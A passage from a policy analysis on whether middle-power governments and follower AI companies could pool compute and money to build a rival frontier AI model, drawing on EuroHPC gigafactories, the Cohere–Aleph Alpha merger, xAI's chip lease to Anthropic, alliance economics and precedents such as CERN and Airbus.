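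If an H100-equivalent chip costs €2.50 an hour, the public buyers' committed purchases would cover only about 1.3 training runs the size of Grok 4's in five years, with nothing left for other researchers. EuroHPC uses that price for an unnamed chip in a worked example. Repeating Grok 4's run takes about 350 million chip-hours. The €400 million committed for a large site would buy 160 million over five years, and the commitments for all seven sites would buy 800 million. However, EuroHPC initially reserves 40–50% of the time for ready-made AI services, aimed mainly at public administrations and small companies. If newer chips halved the price, the number of runs would double. The €8 billion planned for the second phase could multiply it by five.

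A government could also have trouble using its hours all at once. For exceptionally large jobs, such as training a foundation model, the operator has to provide a single block of chips only on a "best-efforts basis", and the public work shares the site with commercial customers. A consortium that had already rented most of its chips to a cloud company could reasonably say it had no such block available.

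A private developer has a better chance. EuroHPC allows a site to begin with a small number of large customers, so Mistral, for example, could rent most of one. At €2.50 an hour, the Grok 4 run would cost about €870 million before any bulk discount. Experiments and other research would probably bring the computing bill to four to ten times that amount, or €3.5–8.7 billion, which the programme does not fund.

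A developer also could not easily combine several gigafactories. It would have to negotiate with separate operators, find a period when all of them had enough free chips, and rely on low-communication training at a scale nobody has yet tried. EuroHPC requires fast connections for smaller sites that support a larger one in the same project, but each of the seven projects has its own contract and customers.

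EuroHPC could remove one obstacle by giving public buyers a firm right to reserve a whole site for several months. Governments could then save up their hours for a joint training run. But private customers would pay less for chips they might have to give up, so the EU and the host country would probably have to buy much more of the site's time to make it worth building.

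## What else have follower governments and firms combined?

While EuroHPC waits for gigafactory bids, follower governments have started several smaller joint projects, and follower companies have made their own deals. The governments mainly share supercomputer time and research money. Canada's Cohere is merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha. But the largest deal by far helps a leader, Anthropic, which rents hundreds of thousands of chips from Elon Musk's xAI, a company that has fallen behind.

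### EUROPA and its share of EuroHPC

In February 2026 the European Commission opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to train one European model with at least 400 billion parameters. The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). On 19 June, a week after Washington's order to Anthropic, the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. Its model will be open source and cover all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). Two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation are members. The consortium plans to release a model with about 500 billion parameters in 2027, according to 葉's *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (2026).

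The Commission associates models of this size with the world's most advanced AI, but parameter count is a poor guide to capability unless the training compute is also known. If EuroHPC's machines together equal 40,000 H100s, with more than half of that capacity in JUPITER, the prize amounts to the use of 1,000 H100s for a year, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Grok 4's training run took about 40 times as many. If EuroHPC had twice the assumed capacity, Grok 4's run would still have taken about 20 times as many operations as the prize provides.

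With that much compute, a model that used all 500 billion parameters for every token could train on only about 4 trillion tokens, whereas a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter implies 10 trillion. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) encourages the mixture-of-experts design, which reduces the compute needed by using only some of a model's parameters for each token. If EUROPA used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the prize would provide enough compute for about 40 trillion tokens. That could produce a useful model, particularly for the smaller European languages, but the model is unlikely to achieve the Commission's aim of outperforming the best existing systems, except on a few tasks.

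Domyn has much more compute of its own. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt* that its Colosseum supercomputer in southern Italy has close to 6,000 Blackwell chips. These are equivalent to more than 14,000 H100s, about 14 times the estimated value of the prize. EUROPA's quality may therefore depend more on how much of Colosseum's capacity Domyn commits to it than on the public award. Domyn raised about $1.1 billion in 2026 but borrowed roughly 90% of it, so it also needs paying customers for its machines.

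Domyn's record is modest so far. It compared its larger commercial model with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. On 20 October it released Domyn Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy. Its chief executive, Uljan Sharka, told reporters that European AI needs more investment and that European companies have to be persuaded to use it.

EUROPA still concentrates compute more than an earlier EU competition did. In that competition, four start-ups out of 94 applicants shared €1 million and 8 million chip-hours on two supercomputers, according to LUMI, one of the two. Each start-up got an average of 2 million chip-hours. On the same assumptions as before, EUROPA would get almost 9 million, on faster chips.

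Another European project, OpenEuroLLM, has trained a 9-billion-parameter model called Prelude and worked on a 32-billion-parameter one. Its models are far smaller than EUROPA's, but the project shows that researchers can share public machines across borders. One of its engineers, Thomas van Osch, works on several European supercomputers from an office in Amsterdam.

### Contests and research networks

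SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, wants up to three new European frontier laboratories, and has chosen to find them through a contest. SPRIND's *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?* sets out the plan:

1. Teams apply by May 2026, and SPRIND funds up to ten of them from July.
2. The teams compete in stages worth up to €25 million per team, and SPRIND drops some after each stage.
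3. In autumn 2028, up to three winners receive help to raise as much as €1 billion each.

The contest is open to teams across Europe, but it divides resources instead of pooling them. That makes sense if nobody knows which approach will work, since ten cheap attempts can reveal more than one expensive one. But some methods work only with large amounts of compute, and €25 million won't buy enough to test them. Most of the winners' €1 billion would also come from investors they have yet to convince.

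If they succeed, a realistic comparison is Z.ai, the Chinese fast follower. €1 billion would last about five years at Z.ai's past rate of spending on R&D compute, though costs have risen since. SPRIND could therefore plausibly produce a fast follower, but not a laboratory that matches OpenAI.

South Korea's science ministry began a similar contest in August 2025, with five teams led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI. Japan's GENIAC programme subsidises computing for domestic developers, each of which trains its own model. Neither programme combines its chips with another country's.

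The EU's RAISE programme is a "virtual institute" that connects existing research groups and has no central laboratory. It has €107 million from the EU's research budget, and another €75 million will help researchers train and move between institutions. CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* lists cancer research, climate modelling and disaster forecasting among RAISE's subjects. The programme will develop gradually until 2034. It may speed up European science, but it has no plan to train a rival to the leading models.

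Another group wants to found a non-profit European laboratory for work on AI agents, reinforcement learning and robots. In February 2026 it had research priorities but no settled funding, location or leadership, according to *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, which shares authors with *Blueprint*, gives two more examples. The Trillion Parameter Consortium brings together supercomputing centres and laboratories from many countries to develop very large models for science. Its members include American institutions, so it does little to balance against the United States. A partnership between the French supercomputing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol studies federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and shares only changes to the model. This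 could help governments that want a joint model but refuse to send sensitive data abroad.

### Canada joins EuroHPC

On 30 October 2026 Canada joined EuroHPC, until then a largely European body. Canadian researchers and companies will be able to apply for time on JUPITER. McLauchlan (2026), in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, quotes Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, describing the benefit as "access to a compute power no one can build alone".

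For now, Canada's entry into EuroHPC mostly gives it access to other countries' machines and adds no chips to the network. Canada plans to build its own public AI supercomputer under a C$890 million programme, and Solomon said the machine could become part of the European network. The government has not yet chosen who will lead the project and expects to announce its choice early in 2027.

Canada and the EU also agreed to take the first steps towards a new transatlantic data cable. About 80% of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States. The cable could also add capacity for joint training, although neither side has described that as a purpose.

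American companies can outspend the Canadian government on computing in Canada. Meta has committed C$13 billion to one data centre in Alberta, while the government has committed C$2 billion to computing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*.

### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Cohere and Aleph Alpha, which both sell AI systems to businesses and governments, announced in April 2026 that they would merge (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*). McLauchlan says Cohere is "effectively acquiring" its German partner. A merger avoids many of the problems of a looser alliance, because one management can decide what to train and which chips to use. It also combines the companies' customers, which neither EUROPA nor EuroHPC can do.

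On 29 October Canada's government said it would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere in return for shares. That is about US$1.14 billion, according to *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence* (Chang, 2026). The other investors include the Canadian telecoms company Bell, Germany's Schwarz Group and Nvidia. The investment is part of a funding round that could reach $7 billion, according to *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026). That figure is probably also in Canadian dollars, which would make it about US$5 billion.

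The government will pay in stages and check Cohere's progress. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists the company's main commitments:

- It will keep its headquarters and legal home in Canada.
- It will create at least 1,000 technical jobs there by 2030.
- It will commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030.

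At the cost per chip in Leicht's budget, C$1.7 billion would buy about 32,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than JUPITER has, and a company of Cohere's size could do a lot with it. But the conditions also limit how far Cohere can pool resources with Germany, because it would have to spend the C$1.7 billion in Canada even if a German site offered cheaper electricity or more room to expand.

### xAI becomes Anthropic's supplier

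xAI merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. In May, Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis. The site gave it more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Customers noticed the difference at once. Anthropic doubled some usage limits on its coding tool and removed restrictions that it had imposed at busy times of day.

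The contract's original price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), which cited SpaceX's stock market filing. By June the deal covered about 325,000 chips at two Colossus sites.

That price is now out of date. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that Anthropic had agreed by October to spend up to $120.5 billion. It will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. At that price, Leicht's $25 billion budget for temporary computing would last about eight months. Google has also agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for about 110,000 chips, according to 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026).

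xAI had chips to spare partly because it could not make them work together. Bloomberg's reporting, which Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, summarises, describes delays on the links between Colossus 1 and xAI's other data centres, as well as mismatched chips. 虎嗅网 adds that the mixture of chips inside Colossus 1 made it hard to train Grok there, so xAI moved the work to Colossus 2. This is a warning for any coalition that hopes to combine its members' machines. xAI owned all its chips and still struggled, whereas a coalition would also have several owners to satisfy.

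xAI was also short of staff. By mid-May it had fewer than five people working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, down from more than 20 a year earlier. 虎嗅网 also reports that talks about working with Mistral broke off. A partnership would have combined one of the largest stocks of chips outside the leading companies with a European team that needed more chips. SpaceX instead agreed to buy the coding company Cursor.

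Commentators disagree about why xAI chose to rent out its compute. Leicht takes the lease as a sign that companies see no business case for being second-best. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, thinks the reason was probably a mix of Anthropic's shortage of chips, xAI's skill at building data centres and SpaceX's wish to look profitable before selling shares. The share sale can't fully explain the lease, because SpaceX expanded it after the shares went on sale in June.

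xAI has not given up on its own models either. SpaceX said in its filing, which Willison (2026) quotes, that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, and Musk has called the lease a short-term arrangement. But *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) describes the company as moving towards renting out compute. Musk has told engineers to pay more attention to revenue per chip than to technical benchmarks, and the company has closed or cut several AI projects. Renting to Anthropic and Google now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

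The lease gives SpaceX some power over Anthropic. Either side can give 90 days' notice to end one agreement from January 2027 and the other from March, so Anthropic could lose a large amount of compute by the end of May. SpaceX told the US financial regulator in June that it could easily find other customers for the chips. A coalition could try to become one of those customers, but it would have to match what Anthropic pays.

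### Why renting pays better than joint training

The June terms work out to about $5.30 per chip per hour. A company that rented out 100,000 chips at that price would earn $4.6 billion a year. Using the chips to train a model would be the better choice only if the model brought in at least that much after salaries and other costs.

A follower can rarely earn as much from a chip as the leader can. Most customers who are willing to pay a high price want the best model, and those who want a cheap one can often use an open-weight model. Anthropic, by contrast, was restricting its customers' use in the spring because it had too few chips, so it could earn more from each additional one. The leader can therefore pay more for a chip than the follower could earn by keeping it.

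Pooling chips does not remove this problem. If five companies each put 100,000 chips into a joint project, together they would give up $23 billion a year in rent. Each would also have to share the income from the model with four partners. If they published the model, as many followers prefer to do, competitors that had contributed nothing could use it.

Pooling could become more attractive to chip owners. Rents will fall if manufacturers catch up with demand, and an owner might accept a lower return to avoid depending on Anthropic or OpenAI. Governments have stronger reasons than companies to make that trade, since they also care about security. They could pay private owners to keep chips in a joint project, but they would have to match the leader's bid.

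Abu Dhabi's G42 also chose to work with a leader. In 2025 it agreed to build a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

### What competition law allows

Competing companies usually can't agree to stop competing, so an alliance of AI developers has to consider competition law. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, but allows some whose benefits outweigh the harm. Regulation 2023/1066 automatically exempts joint research between competitors that meets certain conditions:

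- Their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25%.
- Every partner has full access to the final results.
- The agreement contains none of the terms that the regulation prohibits. For example, the partners can't stop one another from doing their own research in the same field after the project ends.

Mistral, Cohere and Domyn would probably have well below 25% of any market that also included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This would be less certain if regulators defined the market more narrowly, for instance as models that European governments run on their own machines. An alliance above the limit can still be legal, but its members have to show that the benefits justify it.

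American courts generally judge joint research by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. If partners notify the authorities of their project under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, anyone who later sues them successfully over it can recover only their actual losses, instead of three times as much. Full mergers, like Cohere's with Aleph Alpha, go through a separate process in which authorities can review larger deals in advance.

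The law is therefore more favourable to a coalition of followers than to a merger of leaders. Belfield's partnership, which would eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects, would almost certainly need special permission from the US government.

### How small the joint projects are

Anthropic's payments to SpaceX will reach about $102 million a day. Measured against that one contract, the followers' public projects are very small.

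| Project | Money | Equivalent in Anthropic's payments |
|---|---|---|
| EUROPA's computing time, at €2.50 per H100-hour | About €22 million | 6 hours |
| RAISE | €107 million | 1 day |
| SPRIND, if ten teams each received the maximum | €250 million | 3 days |
| LUMI-AI supercomputer | €388 million | 4 days |
| Canada's public supercomputer programme | C$890 million | 6 days |
| Canada's stake in Cohere | Up to C$1.6 billion | 11 days |

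The total is about $2.6 billion, less than Anthropic will pay SpaceX in a month. This is an upper estimate, because SPRIND plans to drop teams along the way and Canada may invest less than the maximum. Including private money, particularly Domyn's loans and the rest of Cohere's funding round, would raise the total, but those companies have to use much of their compute for their own customers.

The money is also divided among projects that don't build on one another. EUROPA, OpenEuroLLM, Cohere and each of SPRIND's teams have their own models and plans. Most national funding must be spent at home, as in the gigafactory programme. An exception is LUMI-AI, a supercomputer in Finland that six countries and EuroHPC are paying for and that the French state-owned company Bull will build with American AMD chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned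 champion*). Most of those countries have therefore agreed to pay for chips in another country, though the machine costs less than a hundredth of what a gigawatt-scale site does.

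## Would the members stay together?

A shared supercomputer like LUMI-AI is fairly cheap, and outsiders have little reason to break up the group that pays for it. A $500 billion project like Leicht's would tempt every member to let the others pay, and it would give Washington a reason to offer some of them a better deal.

### Why allies pay too little

In 1964 the United States spent 9% of its national product on defence, while Luxembourg, another NATO member, spent 1.7%. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, explained the difference without assuming that small countries are less responsible. NATO mainly produced deterrence, which is a collective good because the allies could not exclude a member from it and protecting one more country cost little. An ally therefore paid the full cost of each soldier it added but received only part of the benefit.

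Suppose one more unit of defence costs 10 and is worth 3 to each of five allies. It is worth 15 to the group, so they should buy it together. But no ally will buy it alone, because it would pay 10 for something worth only 3 to itself. In general, if one more unit costs c and is worth bᵢ to ally i, that ally stops buying when bᵢ = c, but the group does best if buying continues until b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = c.

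Large allies tend to pay a larger share of an alliance's costs than they receive of its benefits. In Olson and Zeckhauser's example, once Big Atlantis has bought the defence it wants for itself, its ally Little Atlantis already has more than it would have bought alone, so in the simplest version of the model Little Atlantis spends nothing.

To test their theory, Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by economic size and by the share of national product spent on defence. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, which is moderate, and 14 countries in one year are limited evidence. Portugal was an obvious exception. It had the second-smallest economy of the 14 but spent 7.7% of its national product on defence, partly to suppress an independence movement in Angola. The theory allows for this, since countries spend more when the spending also serves their own purposes.

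NATO's shared pipelines and supply depots are a better test. The allies had negotiated what percentage of the cost each would pay, and the pattern reversed, with smaller countries tending to pay a larger share of their income. This was partly because many of the facilities were in smaller countries, but the same governments still behaved differently under a different payment rule.

A joint AI project could use the same rule. If Canada agreed to pay 10% of whatever the members spent, each extra dollar from Canada would come with nine from the others. Most governments in the gigafactory programme have no such arrangement with one another.

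### When non-payers can lose access

An AI model is easier to withhold than military deterrence, because a developer that runs its model on its own computers can refuse to serve a country that hasn't paid. Economists use the term "club good" for something that many people can share but that its owner can withhold. Abecassis and colleagues rely on this ability to withhold access when they suggest giving more of it to members that contribute more.

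Some benefits would still reach countries that paid nothing. If a joint model forced American companies to lower their prices, or made Washington more reluctant to cut allies off, every follower would gain. If the members published the model, they could not withhold it from anyone. In the Taipei Times, Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan propose an "Airbus for AI" that would train open-source models and give them away. They think companies such as Mistral and Cohere could then move up to 70% of their pre-training money to specialised models and distribution. A company in a country that had contributed nothing could save just as much.

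The threat to refuse access also has to be believable. Once a model exists, serving another country costs only the compute to run it, so a project short of revenue would want to sell to almost anyone. A government that expected this could let others take the risk and become a customer later. Leicht proposes charging latecomers more to join. The members would have to stick to that price even when a large country offered less.

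Olson and Zeckhauser point out that military allies rarely gain by abandoning a small member, because its defeat would strengthen the common enemy. A coalition that locked out Britain would likewise push British ministries towards American suppliers.

A government that hosts a training site might be able to leave the project and keep the model, even if the other members had planned to withhold it. This could happen if the site holds a complete copy, as it would with DiLoCo.

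### How two offers could end a project

Suppose a joint project costs 100 and five members each value it at 30. If they share the cost equally, each pays 20 and gains 10. Washington then offers one member a deal worth 11 to leave, perhaps a large data centre and guaranteed access to the best American models. The member accepts, because it would gain only 10 by staying.

The remaining four now pay 25 each and gain only 5, so an offer worth 6 draws away another. The last three together value the project at 90, which is less than it costs, so they give up. Two offers worth 17 in total have ended a project that would have left its members 50 better off. Threats work the same way, since a tariff that would cost a member 11 is as persuasive as a gift worth 11.

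The example makes several assumptions:

- The project costs 100 however many members it has.
- Members share the cost equally and can leave without a penalty.
- A member that leaves loses all access.
- No member can accept the American offer and stay in the project.
- Members don't pay one another to stay.

Some pooling has no large fixed cost. According to Taylor and Tan, Apertus, an open-source model built in Switzerland, runs on computers contributed by several organisations, including Amazon's cloud service in Switzerland, Exoscale in Austria, AI Singapore and Australia's National Computational Infrastructure. If one left, the model could keep answering questions on the others' computers, though more slowly. This kind of coalition can survive without strong commitments, but it doesn't produce a frontier model.

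Payments between members could also help. When the first member leaves, each of the other four loses 5, so together they could afford to pay it up to 20 to stay. It already gains 10 from the project, so they could match any American offer worth up to 30. But every member would then have a reason to claim it had an offer.

Doubts about the other members make leaving more attractive. If the remaining four think there is a 50% chance the project will collapse before they have to pay, staying is worth only 2.5 to each of them, and an offer of 3 would be enough to make one leave.

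But an American promise is less valuable if Washington might break it. After the coalition collapsed, the United States would have less reason to keep treating its former members well. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the June order came less than two weeks after Anthropic extended Mythos access to partner countries. A sensible government would therefore want something harder to take back, such as a finished data centre on its own territory.

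### Making it expensive to leave

Members could make these offers less effective by paying a deposit that they lose if they leave. Suppose each pays half of its 20 at the start. A member that stays then pays only another 10 for something worth 30, so Washington has to offer more than 20 to draw it away. If a member does leave, the project keeps its deposit, so the remaining four have to cover 90 instead of 100, or 22.5 each.

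| Members still in the project | Offer needed without deposits | Offer needed with deposits of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Five | More than 10 | More than 20 |
| Four | More than 5 | More than 17.5 |
| Three | Project has failed | More than 13.3 |
| Two | Project has failed | More than 5 |
| **Total cost of ending the project** | **More than 15** | **More than about 56** |

Even two remaining members would finish the project, because each would pay only 25 more for something worth 30. Washington would need to draw away four members instead of two, at almost four times the cost.

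Leicht proposes something close to this. Members would commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a form that a government could not simply take back. Limits on early withdrawal of their stakes in the company would also work like a deposit. Leicht considers the advance commitment technically easy but politically difficult.

Reddel and Pataki's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* proposes rewarding members with dividends from commercial models. Dividends give members less reason to stay in the early years, when the project has costs but no income. A deposit gives them a reason to stay from the first day.

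Deposits make joining riskier, however, because a government could lose its money if the others dropped out. CERN's founders reduced a similar risk by having their treaty take effect only after at least seven countries, which together would provide at least 75% of the budget, had ratified it. Members could not leave for the first seven years. An AI coalition could set a similar threshold and collect the deposits only when enough governments had signed.

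Deposits can also trap members in a bad project. If the cost in the example rose to 190 after everyone had paid 10, each member would owe another 28 for something worth 30. All five would continue and end up 8 worse off than if they had never joined. Britain and France had this problem with Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Their 1962 treaty had no exit clause. A new British government wanted to cancel in 1964 but stayed in, partly because France might have taken it to court. The cost rose many times over, and only 14 of the aircraft entered airline service.

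The form of the commitment also matters. A government can't easily recover cash that a joint company has already spent, but it could seize a data centre on its own territory. Chatham House notes that CERN's treaty gives it the privileges and immunities of an intergovernmental organisation, which help protect it from political pressure. The same status would make it illegal to seize an AI data centre, but not physically difficult.

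### Who would join?

The economies of Leicht's core members, the EU, Canada and Australia, are far less equal than those of the five in the example. If they divided $500 billion in proportion to their economies, the EU would pay about $415 billion, Canada $50 billion and Australia $35 billion. If Canada left, the EU's share would rise to about $460 billion, which would be painful but probably wouldn't end the arrangement.

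The greater danger is that a government inside the EU would leave. Germany has roughly a quarter of the EU's economy, so its share would be about $100 billion. If national governments paid separately and Germany left, everyone else's bill would rise by 25%. Paying through the EU's common budget would make it much harder for one government to leave, but the EU's share would take about half of that budget each year for four years.

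European governments don't always agree on how closely to align with Washington. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that France initially opposed joining Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain alliance, before the EU signed in June. Japan and South Korea had joined earlier. Brookings concludes that middle powers still follow American plans when they have built no alternative of their own.

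Leicht has doubts about Japan, South Korea and Britain, which all rely on American security guarantees. He thinks Washington would try to win over individual members with data centres and exemptions from export controls. He considers Britain the ally most likely to meet American conditions on security and political alignment, so it might never join. Without these three countries, the group would lose Japan and South Korea's important positions in the chip supply chain, as well as Britain's AI researchers and capable civil service.

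British policy has so far supported Leicht's view. In April, Liz Kendall, the technology minister, said that working with other middle powers should not be seen as weakening the relationship with the United States, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* recommends that Britain build up its strengths until both Washington and the leading companies have an interest in keeping it supplied, while preparing for a loss of access. A government following that advice would find it hard to refuse a generous American offer.

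Leicht assumes that Washington would reward allies for staying out of a coalition. Britain asked for an exemption in June and didn't get one, but Washington has had little reason to offer such rewards while no serious coalition exists. Leicht expects that one or two more episodes like June's could change which countries are willing to join. Relations between the United States and Canada, once one of the closest US allies, have already deteriorated quickly.

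Canada is now the most enthusiastic candidate outside the EU, though its approach is flexible. In November, David Lametti, its ambassador to the United Nations, described that approach to the Council on Foreign Relations as a mix of sovereign capacity, targeted laws and coalitions on particular issues. Canada can join EuroHPC on those terms, but committing $50 billion to one project for four years would be a much bigger step. Basu argues that middle powers in general tend to form coalitions for particular situations rather than lasting ones, because they see different threats and face different pressures at home.

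Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful, because they think followers share an interest in protecting their sovereignty and values. They propose letting countries choose how deeply to take part, from founding member to research partner. They also think it would help if members had different interests, because no single government could then easily block everyone else's access to the model.

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) also describes growing recognition that middle powers need to cooperate, and argues that Britain should help. This is compatible with Leicht's doubts. Britain could, for example, lead on testing models, where its AI Security Institute already has experience that other governments want to learn from. That would not force it to choose between its partners and Washington, as helping to pay for a rival to American models might.

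The value of membership also depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy distinguishes possible futures by how fast the frontier moves and how far the best models are ahead of open-source and other cheap ones. If the gap is small, a project that costs each member 20 might be worth only 15, and nobody would join. If the gap is large and the United States restricts its best models, a joint model becomes much more valuable, but so does an exemption from the restrictions. Members would therefore be most tempted by offers of an exemption when they most needed the coalition. Winter-Levy expects allies to lobby for exemptions, particularly for their government agencies.

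A member country can also lose a key contribution to the joint developer without its government deciding to leave. In 2014 Google bought the British company DeepMind for more than $500 million, and many people saw the deal as a vote of confidence in British AI. Chatham House now considers it a major strategic loss. Members would need the power to block a similar sale.

### Sites, contracts and votes

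Governments that agree to build something together can still argue for years about where to put it. The partners in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, were deadlocked between a French and a Japanese site from late 2003 until June 2005. France won, and the EU agreed to pay about 45% of the construction cost. Japan would pay only about 9%, but in return for giving way it got a fifth of the research staff posts and the right to propose the first director.

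An AI project would face the same pressure. Leicht expects difficult negotiations over the company's headquarters and thinks some treasuries will insist on spending at home. He would choose founders from different member countries. Reddel and Pataki would allow at most five campuses, with about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips in total. Since the EU has 27 members, most members would have to pay for a campus in another country.

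Charging the host more, as ITER did, is often better than building everywhere. In the five-member example, suppose a single site brings its host jobs and tax revenue worth 10. If the host pays 28 and the others pay 18 each, each member gains 12.

Five sites would probably cost more than one, because training across slow links might take 1.4 times as much compute. Compute makes up a little over half of Leicht's budget, so the total would rise from 100 to about 120, and each member would pay 24. A member would find this as good as a single site with a higher charge for the host only if its local site were worth at least 6 to it. Jobs and taxes alone might not be worth that much, but a government might also value a secure place to run the model if its allies or Washington cut it off.

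Members could also disagree over contracts. The European Space Agency gives companies in each member country work roughly in proportion to what that country pays. This keeps governments contributing but sometimes means using a more expensive supplier. An AI coalition would have less work to share out than a space agency, because much of its money would go to Nvidia. Members would compete for construction, electricity and research jobs.

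Voting could be harder to settle. Every CERN member has one vote, and most decisions need only a simple majority. If the EU, Canada and Australia each had one vote, Canada and Australia could outvote the EU even though it would pay 83% of the cost. If votes were proportional to funding, Canada and Australia would have no real influence. The members could require both a majority of members and a majority of the funding for major decisions, but then the EU could pass any major decision with the support of one partner and block any it disliked.

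### What happened to earlier coalitions

Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN and Airbus as precedents but accept that an AI partnership would have to be faster and more flexible. SEMATECH, a group of American chipmakers, is a closer match for an alliance of companies. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, attracted many members but achieved little.

| Project | Start | Who paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
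| CERN | 1954, with 12 countries | Members, according to national income; at first Britain and France about 24% each and West Germany 18% | World's most powerful particle accelerator in 1959 |
| Airbus | 1970, with French and German companies | Equal French and German shares at first; from 1979 they held 37.9% each, Britain 20% and Spain 4.2% | First airliner in service in 1974; more deliveries than Boeing in 2003 |
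| SEMATECH | 1987, with 14 American companies | About $200 million a year, half from the US government and half from members | American companies regained the largest share of world chip sales in 1993 |
| Gaia-X | Announced in 2019 by Germany, with French support | Membership fees and separate public grants | Standards and pilot projects, but no European rival to the largest cloud companies |

CERN caught up quickly because its members bought one large machine that none would have built alone. It also survived the departures of Yugoslavia in 1961 and Spain in 1969 (Spain later returned), since neither had paid enough for its absence to endanger the laboratory.

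A dispute over a new accelerator was more serious. In the 1960s several members wanted to host it, and in 1968 Britain refused to pay for it. The others approved the project only in 1971, after the designers had moved it next to CERN's existing laboratory, where it could use the older machines and would cost less. Britain then rejoined the plan. An AI coalition could expand an existing site instead of repeating the argument over where to build each new data centre.

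CERN's members have had less reason to leave than an AI coalition's members would. CERN costs less than $2 billion a year, compared with $125 billion for Leicht's project. It publishes its results, which rarely have immediate commercial or military value, so no rival power has tried hard to draw members away. Delay also does less damage in physics. The Large Hadron Collider took more than a decade to build and still found the Higgs boson in 2012, whereas an AI model that arrived ten years late would be useless. However, Chatham House notes that a coalition could add AI chips gradually, which should be faster than building a collider.

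Airbus is the best evidence that a coalition can survive a major defection. Britain helped plan the first aircraft, the A300, but its government withdrew in 1969. Rolls-Royce had by then won a contract to supply engines for an American airliner, Lockheed's TriStar, so Britain had less to gain from the European project. France and Germany carried on, and the British company Hawker Siddeley continued to make the wings. Airbus took 33 years from its founding to overtake Boeing in annual deliveries.

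Several things held the remaining partners together. Each specialised in parts the others needed, and governments lent money that Airbus would repay from sales. Air France and Lufthansa, both state-controlled at the time, were early customers. Other airlines also had a reason to support Airbus, because they didn't want to depend on Boeing.

Sharing work between countries also caused expensive mistakes. Engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse used incompatible versions of the same design software for the A380, and the wiring did not fit. The first aircraft reached its customer almost two years late, and in 2006 Airbus's parent company expected the delays to reduce its profits by €4.8 billion over several years. A coalition that splits one AI system between national teams could make a similar mistake.

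Airbus could take decades because airliners stay on sale for a long time. Updated versions of the A320, which entered service in 1988, still sell well. An AI model can lose most of its commercial value within a year, so a joint developer would have to keep its members paying for one new model after another.

**SEMATECH** is encouraging for companies that want to cooperate without merging. Members paid about 1% of their chip revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year, and had to give two years' notice before leaving. Three of the 14 left in the early 1990s, but the group survived. Economists still disagree about how much it helped the American chip industry's recovery. A trade agreement with Japan, competition from South Korea and Intel's success with processors also contributed.

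SEMATECH's members originally planned to develop manufacturing methods together, but they were reluctant to give their best techniques to competitors. The consortium therefore concentrated on improving the chipmaking equipment suppliers they all depended on. Mistral and Cohere might likewise find it easier to share software for training on different chips than to share their methods for improving models.

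However, SEMATECH's members were all American, and their own government paid half the costs. Their Japanese competitors had no comparable way to pay them to leave. A group of AI followers would be harder to hold together because a leader can offer them money for their chips, as Anthropic did with xAI.

**Gaia-X** aimed to connect European cloud services through common rules. It had no joint product to withhold from outsiders, and its members had no large investment to lose. It admitted Amazon, Microsoft and Google as members, and Scaleway, a French cloud company and co-founder, left in 2021 because it thought the American companies had too much influence. European providers still had only around 15% of their home market in 2022. Hundreds of organisations belonged to Gaia-X, but membership required so little that it didn't show commitment.

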